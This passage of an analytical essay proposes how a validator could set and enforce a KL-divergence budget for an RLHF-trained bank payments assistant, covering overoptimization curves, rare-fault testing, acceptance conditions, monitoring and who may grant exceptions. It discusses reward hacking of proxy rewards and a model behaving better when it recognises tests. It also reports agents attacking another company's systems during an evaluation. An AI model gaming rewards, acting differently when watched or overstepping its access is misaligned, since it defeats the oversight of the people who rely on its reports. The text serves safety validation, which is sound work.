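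An outside validator also needs the weights of both models, or someone trusted to run them. Some outsiders now have roughly this kind of access. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with four independent assessors, who can receive model checkpoints, source code and training data where an evaluation needs them. One of them, Apollo Research, planned to put six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi argues that this falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The access would still be enough to check a KL figure if the checkpoints included the original reference model.

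The next requirement is a curve of true reward against proxy reward and KL, measured with the reward model and optimizer under review. The curve has to extend past the proposed budget, because very different curves can fit the measurements below it. Suppose human ratings show a gain of 1.00 standard deviations at 1 nat and 1.52 at 5 nats. Gao's formulas for PPO and best-of-n both fit these points exactly, but the PPO formula puts the peak at 20.1 nats and the best-of-n formula puts it at 5.9. The best-of-n shape is a plausible alternative, since it fitted Rafailov's DPO results about as well as the PPO formula did. At 20 nats the PPO formula predicts a gain of 1.79 and the best-of-n formula predicts 0.42, so one more measurement there would show which one fits.

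Labels collected far from the reference model are also more informative. If the PPO formula holds with $\alpha = 1$, the curves for $\beta = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.5$ differ by 0.27 standard deviations at 7.4 nats and by 0.67 at 20.1 nats. With equally noisy labels, telling the curves apart takes about a sixth as many labels at 20.1 nats as at 7.4. The developers therefore have to train a pilot policy past its likely peak, keep it away from customers, and pay people to label its responses. These labelers shouldn't be the people whose choices trained the reward model, because they may repeat its mistakes.

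For the tail test, the validator can start with plots of the reference model's scores, but the trained policy's responses matter more. The validator can remove the 1 per cent of those responses with the highest proxy scores and recalculate the average. If the scores are normally distributed, the average falls by less than 0.03 standard deviations. In the Pareto example, where a policy gained 10 points from one response in 200, nearly the whole gain would disappear. But unless the sample is enormous, this check misses a policy that gets the same gain from one response in 200,000, so the validator should also require a fixed range for each response's reward.

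The developers and the bank should then list the faults that matter even if they are very rare. For a payments assistant, these might include sending money without authorization, showing one customer another's account, and telling someone that the deadline for disputing a charge has passed when it hasn't. The developers need to estimate how often the reference model commits each fault. If a fault never appears in $n$ independent samples, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its rate is about $3/n$. To claim a rate of at most one in a million, they would therefore need about 3 million samples without the fault. With 100,000 such samples, they could claim only a rate of at most about 3 in 100,000.

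Finally, the budget has to cover all the drift since the original model, including earlier training rounds and resets. Suppose a previous round used 4 nats of a 7.4-nat budget. Gao and colleagues assume that the square roots add, which is good enough only for planning. Under that assumption, only about 0.5 nats are left, rather than 3.4, because √7.4 − √4 is about 0.72, and 0.72² is about 0.5.

### A hypothetical budget

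Suppose the developers have done all this, trained with PPO, and found that their labels fit Gao's formula with $\alpha$ close to 1 and $\beta$ between 0.4 and 0.5. True reward then starts to fall, according to the peak formula, at 20.1 nats if $\beta$ is 0.4 and at 7.4 nats if it is 0.5. These coefficients are invented for illustration, and a real reward model could have quite different ones.

| Budget (nats) | Gain if $\beta = 0.4$ | Share of peak gain lost | Gain if $\beta = 0.5$ | Share of peak gain lost | Highest rate for a one-in-a-million behaviour |
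|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | 1.63 | 9% | 1.36 | 0% | 58% |
| 11.7 | 1.74 | 3% | 1.32 | 3% | 87% |
| 20.1 | 1.79 | 0% | 1.12 | 18% | 100% |

The larger budget is the worse mistake, because choosing 20.1 nats loses about 18 per cent of the attainable gain if $\beta$ turns out to be 0.5, while choosing 7.4 nats loses about 9 per cent if $\beta$ turns out to be 0.4.

A developer who cared only about average quality would choose 11.7 nats, which loses about 3 per cent whichever value of $\beta$ is correct. The validator has a reason to prefer 7.4, because the signed statement is that true reward has not begun to fall, and at 11.7 nats that would be false if $\beta$ were 0.5. An average also doesn't show which customers would receive the worse answers. A bank that could tolerate a slight decline might reasonably choose a larger budget. In either case, the validator should record the choice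 as a judgment about which error is worse.

The developers should also show how far the budget moves when their assumptions change. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, attached to SR 26-2, lists "a comparison of alternative assumptions and methodologies", in effect a sensitivity analysis, among the ways to test a model. In this example, the peak is very sensitive to the ratio $\alpha/\beta$. When the ratio is 2.5, an error of 1 per cent in it moves the peak by about 5 per cent. If $\alpha$ were 0.9 and $\beta$ 0.5, true reward would peak at 5.0 nats. A policy at 7.4 nats would then lose only 2 per cent of the peak gain, but the signed statement would be wrong. The validator could still accept 7.4 nats if the ratings make an $\alpha$ of 0.9 implausible, but otherwise should approve 5.

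The last column of the table shows why the approval can't depend on average quality alone. Under the bound for a single behaviour, a budget of 7.4 nats allows a behaviour found in one in a million of the reference model's responses to rise to about 58 per cent of the trained model's. If the developers can show only that the original rate is below 3 in 100,000, the limit rises to 76 per cent. These are worst cases, and ordinary training may produce much lower rates, but neither the KL budget nor a good average rating from a few thousand conversations rules them out.

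Tightening the budget doesn't help either. The validator would have to set it at 0.000014 nats to guarantee through KL alone that a one-in-a-million behaviour stays below one in 100,000. If the true reward is normally distributed, no policy could then improve by more than about 0.005 standard deviations, so training would be pointless.

The severe faults therefore need tests of the trained policy itself. If 300,000 realistic trials produce no unauthorized payment, the rate in those conditions is below one in 100,000 with 95 per cent confidence. That isn't low enough for a bank with a million requests a day, because it allows up to ten such payments daily. It also doesn't cover a model that recognizes tests and behaves better in them. The bank would want a control that doesn't depend on the model, such as a separate system that refuses any transfer the customer hasn't confirmed. The trials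 then show how often that control would have to block a payment.

### Conditions for acceptance

The validator should fix the conditions before seeing the results. Otherwise a developer with a disappointing figure can always argue for a slightly different threshold. For the hypothetical assistant, they might be:

| Condition | Hypothetical threshold |
|---|---|
| KL from the original model | Estimate plus two standard errors at most 7.4 nats, overall and for each main type of question |
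| Gain in human-rated quality | Between 1.3 and 1.7 standard deviations |
| Range of the reward | Fixed for every response before any averaging |
| Proxy gain without the top 1 per cent of scores | At least 90 per cent of the full gain |
| Severe faults | None in 300,000 trials for each fault; unconfirmed payments blocked outside the model |
| Wrong answers | Within the bank's existing standard for its staff |

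With a standard error of 0.2 nats, the first condition stops training at a measured divergence of 7.0 nats. The condition applies to each type of question separately because an overall average depends on the mix of questions. If the divergence is 12 nats on disputed payments and 6 on everything else, the average is 6.6 nats when disputes make up a tenth of the questions and 8.4 when they make up four-tenths. If only the average were checked, the same policy would pass in a quiet month and fail in the month after a data breach, when disputes rise.

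The second condition sets both a lower and an upper limit on the gain because it tests the curve. At 7.4 nats the formula predicts a gain of 1.36 if $\beta$ is 0.5 and 1.63 if it is 0.4, and the condition's limits are slightly wider to allow for noise. A gain of 0.9 or 2.5 would mean that the curve behind the budget is wrong, and the validator should ask for an explanation before accepting 7.4. The developers chose the range for $\beta$ partly by judgment, and the agencies write that comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes helps to evaluate such judgment.

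The last condition is included because every other quality measure is relative to the reference model. A model trained from a poor reference can improve on it by 1.5 standard deviations and still quote too many wrong fees.

The validator doesn't always have to reject a model that fails a condition. A policy that fails only the condition for disputed payments could answer other questions while staff handle disputes. If it fails the condition on severe faults, restricting topics doesn't help much when nobody knows what prompts the fault.

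### Monitoring after approval

KL is of little use for judging a policy once training has finished, so monitoring has to rely mainly on outcomes. The bank can compare the assistant's answers with what happened next, including complaints that the bank upheld, fees that staff corrected and payments that customers reversed. Here too, it should set its thresholds in advance. Under the Federal Reserve text, a bank may need to adjust or redevelop a model if deviations persistently fall outside the bank's thresholds.

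Sample size limits what human review can detect. Suppose people review 1,000 conversations a month and normally find errors in 2 per cent of them. A rise to 4 per cent would be obvious within the month. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear in the sample about once every eight years. For rare faults, the bank has to search all its conversations automatically and investigate every confirmed case.

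The bank should also keep having people rate some responses and compare their ratings with the reward model's scores. A growing gap would mean that customers have started asking about things the reward model judges badly. When new kinds of question become common, the developers can measure KL on them, which takes little computing if they have kept the original weights.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that developers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. For a KL budget, the practical difficulty is knowing which parts of the old argument still apply after a change:

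| Change | What the validator needs to see again |
|---|---|
| New reward model, or a new way of combining several | The curve, the human ratings and the tail test |
| New optimizer, penalty, clipping range or KL estimator | The KL calculation, the curve and tests of the new policy |
| New comparisons or training prompts | The curve, and KL on the new kinds of prompt |
| New or reset reference model | Everything, with drift measured from the original |
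| New use, tool or permission | Tests of the reference model, the list of severe faults and the trials |

Any of these changes should suspend the approval for the next training run, even if the developers expect the effect to be small. Replacing PPO with another algorithm, for example, can move the peak by tens of nats. The agencies also advise banks to consider additional analysis when they extend a model beyond its original application. Giving a question-answering assistant the power to move money would clearly be such an extension, and a mistake that was harmless before could become severe even if the model hasn't changed.

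The agencies warn that models relying on common assumptions or data can go wrong together. If a reward model turns out to overrate confident wrong answers, for example, the validator should reopen the approval of every policy trained against it. A trained policy can also pass its faults on to models it helps train. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases in training, describes a recommendation that developers be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models. A bank's vendor would need such records to know which of its other products a faulty policy had helped train.

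### Who may grant an exception

A developer will eventually ask to exceed the budget, perhaps because the proxy score is still climbing and a release date is near. The agencies mention exceptions only to say that good documentation helps a bank track them, and do not say who may approve them. They do warn about conflicts of interest between development and validation, and the head of the training team has such a conflict.

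OpenAI has described two arrangements that could serve as models, though neither concerns KL budgets. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers safeguards for dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs are stricter. According to IT之家, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review each safety case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

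A veto is a better model for exceptions than a recommendation that leadership can reject, which leaves the final decision to the people under the most commercial pressure. With vetoes, a developer has to convince everyone, including someone whose job is safety. But they all work for the same company, so a bank that buys the model should have its own right to refuse.

For the hypothetical assistant, the developers would apply for an exception in writing, and both the validator and a senior executive outside the training team would have to approve it. The exception would state a new limit and an expiry date, such as 11.7 nats for a one-month trial with staff posing as customers. The board's risk committee would receive a list of all exceptions, and internal audit would check that the people who granted them had the authority. No one could grant an exception to the limits on severe faults, because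 arguments for exceeding a KL budget always concern average quality. Several exceptions in a row would suggest that the budget is wrong, and the developers should then measure the curve again.

### The case against any number

Aouad and colleagues describe keeping a trained policy within a preset divergence budget as a consensus recipe. That consensus is far from complete, because some recipes have dropped the KL penalty altogether. There are also serious arguments against quantifying optimization at all.

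A nat of KL doesn't measure the same thing from one training method to another, as the comparison of PPO with best-of-n shows. Gao and colleagues caution that some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting the proxy or the true reward, while a very small change in the right place can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

OpenAI faces a similar difficulty with perplexity, its proposed basis for capability limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI's published values also come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

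This argument rules out a common budget, because if a regulator set a limit of 7.4 nats for every developer, it would not mean the same thing for each of them. The argument still allows a budget for one optimizer and one reward model, since Gao and colleagues found clean trends for a fixed method. Developers could agree on how to derive a budget while arriving at different numbers. The point about small, well-aimed changes is harder to answer, because it also applies within a single method. Direct tests for severe faults partly address it, but they can only find faults that someone thought to list.

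A second argument is that developers learn the curve only by training, so a budget based on it comes too late to limit the run that produced it. This is partly right, but for a product like the bank's assistant, the developers mainly need to know the curve before customers use the model. They can train past the peak, measure, and release an earlier checkpoint. Since they would choose that checkpoint from human ratings anyway, the KL budget mostly adds speed and discipline. KL is available at every step, while a few thousand human ratings can take weeks. A cap fixed in advance also prevents the developers from picking whichever of 20 noisy checkpoints happened to score best.

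Training past the peak is harder to defend when the training itself could do damage, as when OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during an evaluation. Developers then need some evidence beforehand, and smaller runs can supply part of it. OpenAI turned to smaller runs when it delayed its largest one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI now says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

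It is uncertain how well a small run predicts a large one. Gao correctly predicted best-of-n results in advance, but for the same policy, not a larger one. If developers do transfer a limit from a small policy to a large one, they should transfer the KL, not the number of steps. In Gao's experiments, the 6-billion-parameter policy had reached a lower KL than the 1.2-billion-parameter one after the same number of steps, but performance peaked at nearly the same KL for both. Later studies found that policy size did matter, so developers should treat the transferred limit as provisional.

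The RobotCorp case shows how a validator could approve a run on provisional evidence. The decision was whether to fund more work, and the safety case argued only that a full case would be possible once certain controls and evidence were in place. A validator could likewise approve training up to 3 nats, check the first human ratings, and then decide whether to allow 7.4. If the ratings at 3 nats were already below the predicted curve, the run would end there. Each approval would cover only the next stage and would lapse if the promised evidence didn't arrive.

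The last objection is that Goodhart's law applies to the limit too. Once approval depends on staying within 7.4 nats, developers have a reason to use the whole budget and to make the measured KL as small as they can. They might measure KL on easy prompts or reset the reference model. They can also tune the training over dozens of runs to get the highest proxy score at 7.4 nats. That can be harmful even if every run stays within the budget, because the proxy score can rise at a given KL with no gain in quality, as it did with the KL penalty in Gao's experiments. A developer who selects runs by proxy score may therefore be selecting for exploitation of the proxy.

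The validator can block the cruder methods by choosing the prompts, keeping the original weights and recalculating KL independently. It can detect heavy tuning by asking for a record of every run, including the discarded ones. Tuning also shifts the curve, so the validator should treat a much higher proxy score at the same KL as a change of optimizer and ask for new human ratings. A developer can still use the full 7.4 nats under these checks, which is fine if the curve is sound. But if developers treat a KL below 7.4 as proof of safety and stop paying for human ratings, nobody would notice that the peak had moved.
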